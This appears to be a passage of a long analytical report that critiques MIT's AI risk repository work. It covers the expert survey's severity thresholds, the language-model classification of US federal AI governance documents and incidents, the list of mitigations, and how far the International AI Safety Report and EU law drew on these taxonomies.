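| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

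The harms grouped at the same level are far from equal. The lower limit of "catastrophic" equates one death with $100,000 of financial loss, which seems much too low. An event that killed 900,000 people would be "severe", while a loss of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output, would be "catastrophic". One expert, who called the question on inequality and employment "severely flawed", pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would reach the catastrophic threshold even if society as a whole was flourishing.

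The team acknowledges that the levels may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. Because the experts gave one set of points for all ten kinds of harm, nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities concerns deaths. The team's description of a catastrophe as "more than 1 million deaths or more than USD 100B" is accurate, but readers are likely to remember the deaths more than the money.

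The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. Six experts who tested the survey, thinking aloud as they answered, objected that this was too low. Some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the level below unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion does not fit any level. The team decided against adding a sixth level because it would demand too much of the experts. One participant asked how to classify a loss in the gap, and experts probably classified such losses differently.

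Even the higher threshold may be too low. In several comments, one or more respondents put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion spread over the five years, and claimed that cyberattacks and scams involving AI already exceed it. On that reading, the catastrophe is already happening, and the right answer is close to 100%. Someone who pictured a single disaster costing $100 billion would give a much lower figure. The scale does not specify whether to add up losses over the five years, and this could easily affect the answers more than any disagreement about AI.

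The lower levels, by contrast, are too easy to reach. A risk counts as "substantial" if AI causes just $1 million of losses worldwide in five years, and as "severe" at $100 million. One expert pointed out that a single lawyer who submits a brief with invented cases could cause $10,000 of damage, which is enough to reach the "minor" level. Almost any widespread risk will therefore score at least 3 on financial grounds, which probably helps explain why the mean severities are so close together.

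### Some risks are causes of others

The experts had to rate risks separately even though some of them lead to others. Competitive dynamics rarely hurts anyone directly, but it may push companies to release unsafe systems in a hurry. One expert raised their rating of this risk after deciding that many severe scenarios stem from competition, and another blamed competition for a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide. By contrast, one expert gave lack of transparency a low chance of harm because they thought other risks on the list already covered its consequences.

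Experts can attribute all later harms to the original cause or count only direct harm. Both approaches make sense, but races between companies and weak governance will always score highly under the first and close to zero under the second. The survey left this choice to each expert, so competitive dynamics may have scored high on severity partly because the experts who rated it took the broader view.

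The overlap between dangerous capabilities and weapons makes some entries in the MIT database hard to place, and it affects the ratings too. In the supplement, the team says it chose the MIT taxonomy partly because its designers meant the categories to be mutually exclusive, but elsewhere in the paper it acknowledges that these two overlap in practice. It's safer to treat them as one large risk that experts rated twice, with very similar results, than as two separate risks of about 21% each.

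False information may rank in the top five because experts misunderstood its definition, which covers AI systems that *inadvertently* produce or spread errors, such as a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of medicine. The two comments the team published on its severity are about deliberate deception. One is about scams, and the other is about false information keeping fascist governments in power. Those belong under fraud and disinformation, which are separate risks in the survey. Two comments don't prove that most of the 71 experts made this mistake, but the team chose them partly because they represent patterns across several experts.

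### How much of the risk does AI add?

When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would not change much, he suggested, AI may not have increased the risks at all. It may only have become associated with them because people are building it into almost everything. Slattery had not replied by 24 July 2026.

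One of the experts had asked a similar question during the survey. Hospitals use a formula to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work, and some versions give estimates that are too high for certain groups, who are then less likely to get a transplant. The expert wondered whether to count all the resulting deaths as harm, or to compare them with the outcome under the most likely alternative, an expensive blood test that many of the same patients could not afford. The paper doesn't define a baseline, so each expert had to choose one.

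The comments suggest that some experts counted harm that would have happened without AI. On loss of consensus reality, one expert listed the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths during the COVID pandemic as examples of the harm that disagreement can cause. Another wrote that environmental damage was severe before AI and that AI adds significantly to it. Such answers make the figures hard to interpret as risks from AI.

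Grilo's objection is strongest for old problems that AI may worsen, such as crime, pollution and inequality. It is weaker for dangerous capabilities, most of which would not exist without advanced AI. Comparing the two scenarios also partly answers the objection. If the experts expect measures aimed at AI to reduce the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, they must attribute at least that difference to AI. A future survey could resolve the question by adding a third scenario in which AI stays as it is today.

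### What happened to AI welfare?

The team collected ratings for AI welfare but left them out of its main figures. None of the ten kinds of harm covers harm to an AI system, so the instructions told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it "where appropriate". Many found this difficult. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that the risk amounts to nothing, but thought that otherwise the suffering could be far worse than that of all factory farming. Another worried mainly that people might make harmful decisions because they wrongly believed that AI systems can suffer.

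The team sensibly left the AI welfare ratings out of the figures and warns readers not to take the low scores as a sign that the subject is unimportant. But the team also claims that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. AI welfare is one of the 24, so this claim depends on ratings that the team considers too unreliable to show, and it would have been more consistent to limit the claim to the other 23 risks.

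The 5% minimum is suspicious because it also applies to toxic content and to AI that works less well for some groups. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in each, whatever they believe, although one expert put 70 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and none on "catastrophic" for unfair discrimination under business as usual. One participant wondered how much of the effect of mitigations came from a habit of moving estimates by round numbers like 5 or 10.

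### Experts and forecasters

The panel probably overestimates the level of risk. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are likely to worry about it more than other experts, and each person rated only the risks in which they specialise. The team acknowledges both problems, and also that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America and 68% were men. Of those who named their type of employer, only nine worked at a leading AI company and 12 worked in government. The experts also had no record of accurate predictions. In earlier research, specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", people who have predicted other events unusually well. The team chose specialists because a general forecaster might not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart, which is a good reason to trust the panel's ranking more than its percentages.

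An average can also misrepresent what a typical expert thinks. If three-quarters of the panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and the rest at 65%, the average would be 20%, which no expert believes. The team reports that the experts disagreed sharply about how many points to give to "catastrophic", most of all for risks with no history, such as misalignment and power centralization. The paper gives only average probabilities, but anyone can calculate the medians from the public data, and they would probably be lower.

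Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, ranging from 0.01% to 0.35% according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts' figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range. But one of the tournaments, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, counted only events that kill at least about 800 million people, and had no alternative threshold for financial loss. Someone could consistently believe that AI has a 20% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, a 2% chance of killing a million people and a 0.1% chance of killing 800 million. The tournament estimates therefore don't refute the experts' estimates, but they do show how much the probability depends on the threshold for a catastrophe.

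The team also reports that its results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is weak support, because a forecast as low as 2% would count as agreeing with an estimate of 20%. The question it cites, from the forecasting site Metaculus, is about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, which is a thousand times fewer deaths than the team's threshold but twice the financial loss.

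MIT's public summary goes further and claims that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The paper supports this with two sets of American guidelines on dam safety. Engineers apply such guidelines to a particular dam and the people who live below it, whereas the survey's 10% combines deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy worldwide. The conclusion may still be right, because even a 1% chance of a million deaths would justify great effort. But to compare AI with dams, the team would need to ask its experts about deaths alone.

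## What happens when laws, incidents and safeguards are sorted by the MIT taxonomy?

US federal documents on AI mention security weaknesses about 16 times as often as the concentration of power, although experts in MIT's survey ranked concentrated power among the most likely causes of a catastrophe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative made this comparison possible by sorting laws and other governance documents into the same 24 subdomains as its risk database. It has also sorted reported incidents this way, and has collected recommended safeguards under a separate taxonomy. People checked the classification of every safeguard, but the team relied on a language model and spot checks for the laws and incidents, so those results depend on how accurately the model classifies them.

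### How a language model rates a law

The governance documents come from AGORA, an archive run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It collects laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that directly address AI, most of them from the US federal government. It usually leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, such as a ban on fraud that doesn't mention it.

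Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot on six documents to choose a language model for *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. CSET, which took part, reports that they compared five models with six human reviewers and selected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then classified more than 950 documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that an April 2026 update raised the total to over 1,000.

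Six documents are very few for testing 24 subdomains. The model later found multi-agent risks in about 1% of federal documents, so six documents picked at random would probably have contained none. The pilot can't have shown much about whether the model detects the rarest risks.

The April update also replaced a five-point scale with a three-point one that the team considered more reliable, and changed the model's instructions to make it less overconfident. The newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven describes these changes in its summary, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. A document now scores 1 if it does not mention a risk, 2 if it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 ("good coverage") if it gives explicit measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

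For example, a bill that warns in passing about chatbots stating the wrong dose of a medicine would score 2 for false information. If it also set out how developers must test answers about doses and report failures, it would score 3.

Many of the documents have no legal force. The same newsletter reports that the model classified the vast majority as binding "hard law", but only 44% of those are enacted. 43% are defunct, probably in large part because they were bills that never passed, and 12% are still proposals. The map therefore shows what officials and legislators have written about, which can differ a lot from what the law requires.

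### What US federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed results. For the 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026, it counts how many mention each risk and how many of those cover it well. The table shows 15 of the 24 subdomains. Its last column gives the share of frameworks in the MIT AI Risk Repository that mention the same risk.

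| Subdomain | Federal documents that mention it | Of these, good coverage | Share of all 684 | Share of frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 73 | 49% | 34% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 | 39% | 27% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 | 38% | 56% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 | 37% | 21% |
| Compromise of privacy | 184 | 48 | 27% | 56% |
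| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 163 | 72 | 24% | 30% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 18% | 26% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 | 13% | 63% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 6% | 49% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 6% | 38% |
| Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 36 | 7 | 5% | 44% |
| Power centralization | 21 | 1 | 3% | 41% |
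| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 | 2% | 32% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 | 1% | 7% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 | 0% | 3% |

The wider map of more than 1,000 documents shows a similar pattern. Security, robustness, privacy and transparency are among the most covered subdomains, while AI welfare, multi-agent risks, devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm are the least covered. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that the well-covered risks fit existing legal concepts more easily. Legislators can adapt existing rules to protect data or computer systems, but they have no obvious precedent for a law on groups of AI agents.

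Almost half of the frameworks mention the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, but only 38 federal documents do. Federal documents mention dangerous capabilities about three times as often. This may be because legislators find it easier to write about what a system can do, such as help with a cyberattack, than about what goals it might develop.

One would expect most percentages to be lower for federal documents than for frameworks, because a federal document may cover just the training of one agency's staff. Only security, governance failure and competitive dynamics have higher federal percentages, and the model's mistakes are a likely reason for two of the three.

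### Where the model gives too much credit

Under the scoring instructions, a law that sets up an oversight board shouldn't count towards "governance failure" unless it describes how oversight might fail. The model often counts such laws anyway, because they contain phrases like "risk management". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model's interpretation of the category is "not correct enough" to support the finding that governance failure is among the most covered risks.

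Hung and colleagues still include governance failure among the risks that receive the most attention. They list relying on a language model as a limitation and suggest that later work should account for classification errors in the estimates, but they do not exclude governance failure or mark its figures as unreliable.

The model may make a similar mistake with competitive dynamics. A document that urges the United States to stay ahead of China uses much of the same language as one that warns about unsafe races between developers. Only 41 of the 251 documents have good coverage, which fits this explanation but could also mean that legislators worried about racing and had no remedy to propose. Reading a few dozen of the documents would show which explanation is right.

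Over-crediting also affects the paper's claim that federal documents treat most risks superficially. Hung and colleagues measure depth by dividing the number of documents with good coverage of a risk by the number that mention it. If many mentions are false, the second number is too high and the documents look shallower than they are. Hung and colleagues suggest that brief mentions could be a sign of "symbolic governance", in which officials acknowledge a risk without doing anything about it, but they note that length alone can't establish this. Some of the brief mentions may not be about the risk.

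### Is finance neglected?

Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with the sector ratings from the MIT expert survey. The typical expert rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 of the 684 documents mention finance. To measure such mismatches, the team calculated a score for every pair of a risk and a sector:

Divergence = (V − 1) / 4 − S

V is the experts' vulnerability rating from 1 to 5, so the first term runs from 0 to 1. S is the share of documents on the risk that also mention the sector. For example, experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, and 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance. If V is 5 in this case, the divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80.

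A second version also accounts for depth by replacing S with √(S × D′), where D′ = 0.1 + 0.9D and D is the share of documents on that risk and sector with good coverage. If D were 30%, for example, D′ would be 0.37, the coverage value would be √(0.20 × 0.37) = 0.27, and the divergence would be 0.73. The team squares the 24 divergences for each sector, averages them and takes the square root. Finance and health care have the largest totals in this version.

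The formula subtracts a share of documents from a rating of vulnerability, which is a different kind of quantity. A sector with a middling rating of 3 would need to be mentioned in half of all documents on a risk to score zero. The formula also squares the difference, which removes any minus sign, so a sector with far too much coverage would look the same as one with far too little. Hung and colleagues acknowledge the two quantities aren't comparable in absolute terms and say the scores only rank sectors relative to one another.

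The bigger problem is that AGORA usually excludes general laws. Banks and hospitals follow extensive rules, many of which apply whether or not they use AI. According to the newsletter's summary, the model also depends on explicit sector terms, so it may miss a law that covers lenders without naming their industry. Hung and colleagues reasonably reply that AI may create problems that older rules don't solve, such as lending decisions that nobody can explain, but checking this would require reading the financial rules.

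Even the fraud example is uncertain, because the paper's appendix swaps the definition of fraud with that of cyberattacks and weapons. If the model used the definitions as printed, the 20% is the share of documents on cyberattacks and weapons that mention finance, which would be much less surprising.

### Sorting 1,600 incidents

The AI Incident Tracker applies the taxonomy to about 1,600 cases of reported harm from the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public and specialists. A language model reads the reports on each case and assigns a domain, a subdomain, the three causal codes and a risk level under the EU AI Act. It also rates ten types of harm on a five-level scale like the expert survey's, from negligible to catastrophic. The three most common domains are discrimination and toxicity; malicious actors; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

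The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a first test of the method. Two people with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents, then discussed their disagreements to reach a consensus. Eight language models classified the same incidents, and the team checked how often each model matched the consensus.

The team measured agreement on severity with a weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and small disagreements count less than large ones. Before their discussion, the two reviewers' agreement was only 0.31, which the usual scale calls "fair". Their agreement on EU risk levels was higher, at 0.56. Kappa can be low even when people usually agree if nearly all the ratings are the same, which may apply here because most incidents probably cause negligible harm of most types. Still,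 the result suggests that an individual severity score depends a good deal on who assigns it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) treats some uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of harm as unavoidable.

Several models matched or beat the agreement between the two reviewers on severity, domain and causal codes. On EU risk levels, four of the eight did worse than chance. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions. With all the suggested changes, Opus 4.6 reached the reviewers' level of agreement on all five classifications.

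The MIT AI Risk Initiative now tells users that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a consensus removes some of each reviewer's mistakes and so is easier to agree with than a single expert. The team also improved the tool's instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the final test, so they may work less well on other incidents. With only ten incidents, one changed answer moves the score for domains by ten percentage points. The team calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one, with some incidents set aside for checking.

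The trends in the tracker may not reflect changes in how often each kind of incident happens. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share involving lack of capability or robustness fell. Since the shares must add up to 100%, more reports of faked voices and videos would reduce the share of technical failures even if those failures were as common as before. Journalists and volunteers may also have become more interested in fakes.

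### Why incidents reveal little about catastrophes

The absence of a catastrophe from past incidents is weak evidence that none will happen. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe had been the same every year for ten years, and none occurred. At the 95% confidence level, this would rule out only an annual chance above about 26%. The experts' estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities over five years works out to a little under 5% a year. At that annual risk, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would have been about 62%.

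The real evidence is weaker still, because today's systems can do things that systems ten years ago could not. Adding more small incidents doesn't help much either, since even a thousand reports of biased hiring tools or faked celebrity videos provide almost no evidence about whether an AI system could help someone make a pathogen. Reports of near misses would be more useful, but companies have little reason to volunteer them.

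The tracker also misses harm that builds up slowly. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident scores above "negligible" for direct environmental damage. Data centres use electricity and water every day, but nobody reports this routine use as an incident. Job losses and the gradual concentration of power are probably hard to record for the same reason.

### A separate list of safeguards

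In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 mitigations (actions that make a risk less likely or less harmful) from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. The documents included the International AI Safety Report, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian bill. They considered sorting the mitigations by the risk each one addresses, but found that more of them fitted a scheme that combined the stage in a system's life with whether the measure was technical or organisational.

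| Category | Mitigations | Largest subcategory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management (125) | A risk assessment before release |
| Technical and security | 101 | Model safety engineering (38) | Safeguards that constrain a model's behaviour |
| Operational process | 295 | Testing and auditing (127) | An outside evaluation of a system |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Risk disclosure (44) | A report on the results of safety tests |
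| Not classified | 16 | | "Avoiding hype" |

The four categories have 23 subcategories. The smallest are staged deployment (releasing a system to a few users first) and conflict-of-interest protections, with eight mitigations each, followed by model alignment with nine, whistleblower protection with ten and environmental impact with 11. Saeri and colleagues caution that these measures may be important or widely used even though the documents seldom mention them.

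The mitigation counts, like the number of entries in the risk database, depend on which documents were included and how finely each one divides its subject. Two documents, one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and one from the British government, supply 373 of the 831 mitigations (45%). "Model alignment" may be small only because documents list it as a single item, although it is an entire field of research. The team chose the 13 documents for their prominence, without a systematic search, and most were written for developers of the most capable systems. Measures for users, buyers or regulators are therefore probably under-represented.

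The team found language models unreliable for extracting the mitigations because they sometimes invented, merged or left out items. Models were more useful for suggesting categories, since a person reviewed every suggestion. Classifying documents for the governance map requires a simpler judgement about each one, so the same failures may be less common there. But a tendency to leave things out would matter a great deal, because people use the map to find gaps.

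The list does not cover how well any safeguard works or how much it costs. Four of the 13 documents don't link their mitigations to risks, and two only imply the links. Saeri and colleagues call linking mitigations to risks a critical next step. Until someone does this, hospital staff worried about wrong doses can look up "testing and auditing" but not the tests that would catch dosing errors.

### What the Risk Navigator adds

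The AI Risk Navigator, released in April 2026, lets users browse these collections in one place, where previously they had to search separate databases. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) explains that each subdomain has a page showing its definition, risks from the literature, incidents and governance documents. Michaels and colleagues describe the result as "co-location rather than synthesis", so readers have to work out the connections themselves.

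Environmental harm appears in 38% of frameworks, 6% of US federal documents and almost no incidents. A reader could conclude that academics exaggerate the problem, that legislators neglect it, or that incident databases can't capture it. The third explanation is certainly part of the answer, but a reader couldn't tell that from the figures alone.

Each incident gets only one subdomain, while a governance document can count towards all 24. An incident in which criminals exploit a security flaw to steal private data must go under only one of fraud, security or privacy, but a law on the same problem can appear under all three. Comparing the number of laws with the number of incidents would therefore be misleading, and Michaels and colleagues say they limited the comparisons they display for reasons like this. They also hope to connect the risk and mitigation taxonomies in a later version.

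### Which gaps are real?

Over-crediting adds documents to a subdomain, so it cannot explain why a risk has so few. It would be more serious if the model missed relevant documents. For example, it might miss a bill against colluding pricing algorithms, which concerns a multi-agent risk even if the bill never uses that term. But the largest gaps would remain even if the model made many such errors. If it had missed four out of every five federal documents on power centralization, the true number would be 105, still less than a third of the number for security.

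*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) also offers some outside support. It scored 21 prominent laws, company policies and declarations from several parts of the world against 29 types of risk. The average score was 0.64 out of 3, and economic and societal risks were almost entirely unaddressed. One author chose and scored the documents, but he used a different taxonomy and a more international selection, so he is unlikely to have reproduced the MIT map's mistakes.

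US federal documents about AI therefore seem to rarely address power centralization, the devaluation of human work, multi-agent risks or AI welfare. Laws that don't mention AI can still address some of these risks. Competition law can limit a company's power, and copyright law can protect an artist. The gap is probably widest for multi-agent risks and AI welfare, where older laws offer less to build on, though whether AI welfare needs legislation depends on whether AI systems can be harmed.

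Small differences in rank mean much less. Between 36 and 41 federal documents mention each of five subdomains: inequality and employment, toxic content, environmental harm, AI pursuing its own goals, and pollution of the information ecosystem. A few errors could put these five in any order. Security is well ahead in mentions, but almost the same number of documents cover security (73), transparency (72) and robustness (71) well.

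## Have governments and international bodies used these taxonomies?

The clearest official use of the MIT AI Risk Repository is in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. The 2026 edition cites the repository at least four times but uses its own scheme to classify AI risks. As far as can be traced, EU law has influenced academic taxonomies more than they have influenced it, since academics built their taxonomies from the EU's definitions and documents.

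### Four levels of use

A government can mention a taxonomy without changing anything it does. The table describes four levels of use, illustrating each with a hypothetical health ministry writing rules for medical chatbots.

| Level | What the record has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | An official document names the taxonomy | A footnote lists it as further reading |
| Consulted | The taxonomy informed the work | Minutes show that staff searched it for risks they had missed |
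| Adapted | The document takes over some of its categories | The ministry's guidance has a chapter for each of MIT's seven domains |
| Binding | The taxonomy shaped a legal requirement | Developers must test for every risk in a listed subdomain before release |

Similar wording alone does not show that officials adapted a taxonomy. Words like "privacy" and "discrimination" appear in many lists of AI risks, and two lists may share them because both draw on the same older law.

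### What the MIT team claims

The MIT AI Risk Initiative counts more than 360 citations of its work, including in the 2025 and 2026 editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. It also counts more than 50 presentations and other engagements, including talks at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The team says policymakers and governments use its work to map risks and policies, inform risk assessments, and provide a shared reference for discussions.

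These are the team's own statements. The citation count does not separate officials from academics. A talk at an agency shows only that some of its staff had a chance to hear about the repository, which is less than any of the four levels requires. The talk would matter much more if NIST or the SEC had published a document that cited the repository.

The team also publishes six testimonials, none from a government body. They come from Yoshua Bengio (chair of the *International AI Safety Report*), a Georgetown University faculty member, staff at three companies, and the head of AI safety governance at the non-profit Partnership on AI, who credits the repository with helping "the policy community" to have better-grounded discussions.

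The repository also featured at the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The Paris Peace Forum's project listing for the summit, *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025), describes the database as a tool to help decision-makers in government, research and industry. It gives figures from the repository's first version, which the team had already replaced. The listing is evidence of publicity and of the intended audience, but not of use.

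### A report that governments requested but did not write

Governments supported the *International AI Safety Report*, but independent researchers wrote it and had full control over its content. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, nominated experts to advise on the 2026 edition, and the UK's AI Security Institute helped to run its secretariat. The nominated experts gave only technical feedback, and a disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. The report makes no policy recommendations.

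A citation in the report therefore shows that researchers writing for governments found a source useful, not that any of the 30 countries did. The United States is a particularly doubtful case. It had a Department of Commerce member on the 2025 advisory panel but is not among the countries named in the 2026 edition, though that list may be incomplete.

### What the citations support

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second edition, cite the repository twice in a passage about testing. It is one of four sources for their argument that benchmark scores do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use. The repository is a poor source for this argument because it collects risks from documents and contains no tests of models. They may have cited it because most of its entries describe risks that arise after deployment.

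The same passage has much better evidence from an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. A developer who looked only at benchmark scores could easily miss a chatbot's tendency to give wrong doses.

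The other citation in the passage supports the claim that AI has too many uses and risks for anyone to design a test for every failure, and a catalogue of several hundred risks does illustrate this.

Two more citations concern how an organisation can identify risks. Bengio and colleagues list seven methods, including bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws), forecasting and risk taxonomies. They cite the repository and the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues as examples of risk taxonomies. In the text, they call both taxonomies and threat modelling (working out how a particular harm could come about) "prominent". They also cite the taxonomies by Shelby and colleagues and by Abercrombie and colleagues, and describe such lists as a starting point for specifying the important risks in a particular application.

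The passage names Meta and Anthropic as companies that use threat modelling, but it names no organisation that uses taxonomies. It is good evidence that experts consider taxonomies a normal part of risk management, but it does not show that any organisation has relied on one.

The taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues is also cited, but only as a source on one risk, and without using its 13 categories. The risk is that when many sectors depend on the same few models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them at once.

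The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) states that comprehensive risk taxonomies can help developers identify risks from the earliest stages of design. The MIT AI Risk Initiative counts this edition among the works that cite the repository.

All of these uses belong at the lowest level, "cited". The 2026 edition could arguably count as "consulted", since its writers evidently knew the repository and used it to support several statements, but those statements would read the same without it.

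### Who wrote the report

Some of the report's writers had also helped to write the taxonomies. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the MIT repository, was in the writing group for both editions. Carina Prunkl, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Lucia Velasco, who co-wrote the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues, helped to write the 2026 edition, and Prunkl was one of its two lead writers.

The sentence that recommends taxonomies as a starting point cites four of them, and members of the 2026 writing team co-authored three. Casper worked on MIT's, Kasirzadeh on the one by Weidinger and colleagues, and Shalaleh Rismani on the one by Shelby and colleagues. Harmony Intelligence, a company that collaborated on the MIT repository, was among the industry reviewers of both editions.

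This overlap makes the citations weaker evidence that a work has spread than citations by strangers would be. They come from the author's colleagues, or possibly from the author, since the lists of contributors don't identify who wrote which passage. The overlap could also let taxonomies influence official work without anyone recording it. It isn't improper, because the field is small and a report on AI risk should involve people who have studied the subject.

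### The same risks under different headings

Both editions divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The 2025 edition has 13 headings within these groups and the 2026 edition has eight. The table matches the headings to the nearest MIT subdomains, though some matches are rough.

| Group | Heading | 2025 | 2026 | Nearest MIT subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content and crime | Yes | Yes | Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation |
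| | Influence and manipulation | Yes | Yes | Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale |
| | Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Cyberattacks, weapons, and mass harm |
| | Biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes | Cyberattacks, weapons, and mass harm |
| Malfunctions | Reliability | Yes | Yes | Lack of capability or robustness |
| | Bias | Yes | No | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation |
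| | Loss of control | Yes | Yes | AI pursuing its own goals |
| Systemic risks | Labour market | Yes | Yes | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality |
| | Human autonomy | No | Yes | Loss of human agency and autonomy |
| | Global divide in AI research | Yes | No | Power centralization |
| | Market concentration and single points of failure | Yes | No | Power centralization |
| | Environment | Yes | No | Environmental harm |
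| | Privacy | Yes | No | Compromise of privacy |
| | Copyright | Yes | No | Devaluation of human effort |

The report did not take this structure from MIT. The second chapter of the 2026 edition, which sorts and describes the risks, does not cite the repository. The first citation is in the third chapter, on managing risk.

In the documented borrowing of content, the MIT AI Risk Repository draws on the report, including its interim and 2025 editions in the repository's collection. The report now also uses the repository as a source.

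The schemes differ most in what they count as a risk. MIT has subdomains for competitive dynamics, governance failure and lack of transparency. Bengio and colleagues instead treat all three as obstacles to managing risk. In their account, competition penalises companies that delay a release for more testing, researchers often cannot explain a model's output, and laws take years to write while AI systems improve from month to month.

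This arrangement lets an official responsible for public health look up biological risks in one chapter and find out in the next why nobody can yet guarantee that a safeguard works. In the MIT scheme, both would be entries in the same list. The report's structure also partly avoids mixing causes with harms, a problem that Gipiškis and colleagues saw in MIT's domains. But it has no place for many less familiar risks, such as AI welfare.

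The two schemes also group risks differently. The report gives biological and chemical weapons their own section, while MIT puts them in one subdomain with cyberattacks. The report's division seems better for governments, because the agencies that prepare for epidemics seldom also protect computer networks.

### One word, two meanings

The *International AI Safety Report* uses the heading "systemic risks" for broad effects on society, which in the 2026 edition means effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. A biological attack does not fall under that heading, but under the EU AI Act, a model that helped terrorists cause an epidemic would be a central example of systemic risk.

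An official who searched the report's chapter on systemic risks for the risks the EU calls systemic would therefore find job losses and overreliance on chatbots, but not weapons or cyberattacks. The two influential official texts use the same term for largely different things, a confusion that a shared taxonomy is supposed to prevent.

### How European law shaped the taxonomies

The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Uuk and colleagues adopted this definition and the Act's definition of systemic risk, so the law shaped their taxonomy. EU rules also partly shaped *AIR 2024*.

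These origins make it hard to prove that the taxonomies influenced regulators in turn. If a regulator publishes a list that closely resembles the one by Uuk and colleagues, the regulator may have read their paper, or both may have followed the Act. Only a citation, a drafting record or a category that the list shares with the paper but not with the Act could show which happened.

An academic taxonomy could most obviously gain legal force in Europe through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025. The code explains how developers can meet the EU AI Act's requirements on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. For the most advanced models, it covers evaluations, risk assessment, risk reduction, information security and serious-incident reporting. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic,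 Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

The code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with a binding law. If its drafters had taken a category from an academic taxonomy, the case would count as "adapted" and come close to "binding", because a company that followed the code would have to assess that risk. There is a documented link in the other direction, as MIT's list of safeguards draws on a draft of the code.

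### Can a survey's catastrophe be a lawyer's catastrophe?

The Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum for deaths or financial losses, whereas a catastrophe in MIT's expert survey requires more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

A failure of medical chatbots that killed 10,000 people across Europe would therefore be "severe" but not "catastrophic" in the survey. Under the Act, it could well count as a systemic risk that had materialised, if it resulted from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A regulator would be misusing the experts' 21.5% for dangerous capabilities by quoting it as the likelihood that a systemic risk in the legal sense will materialise.

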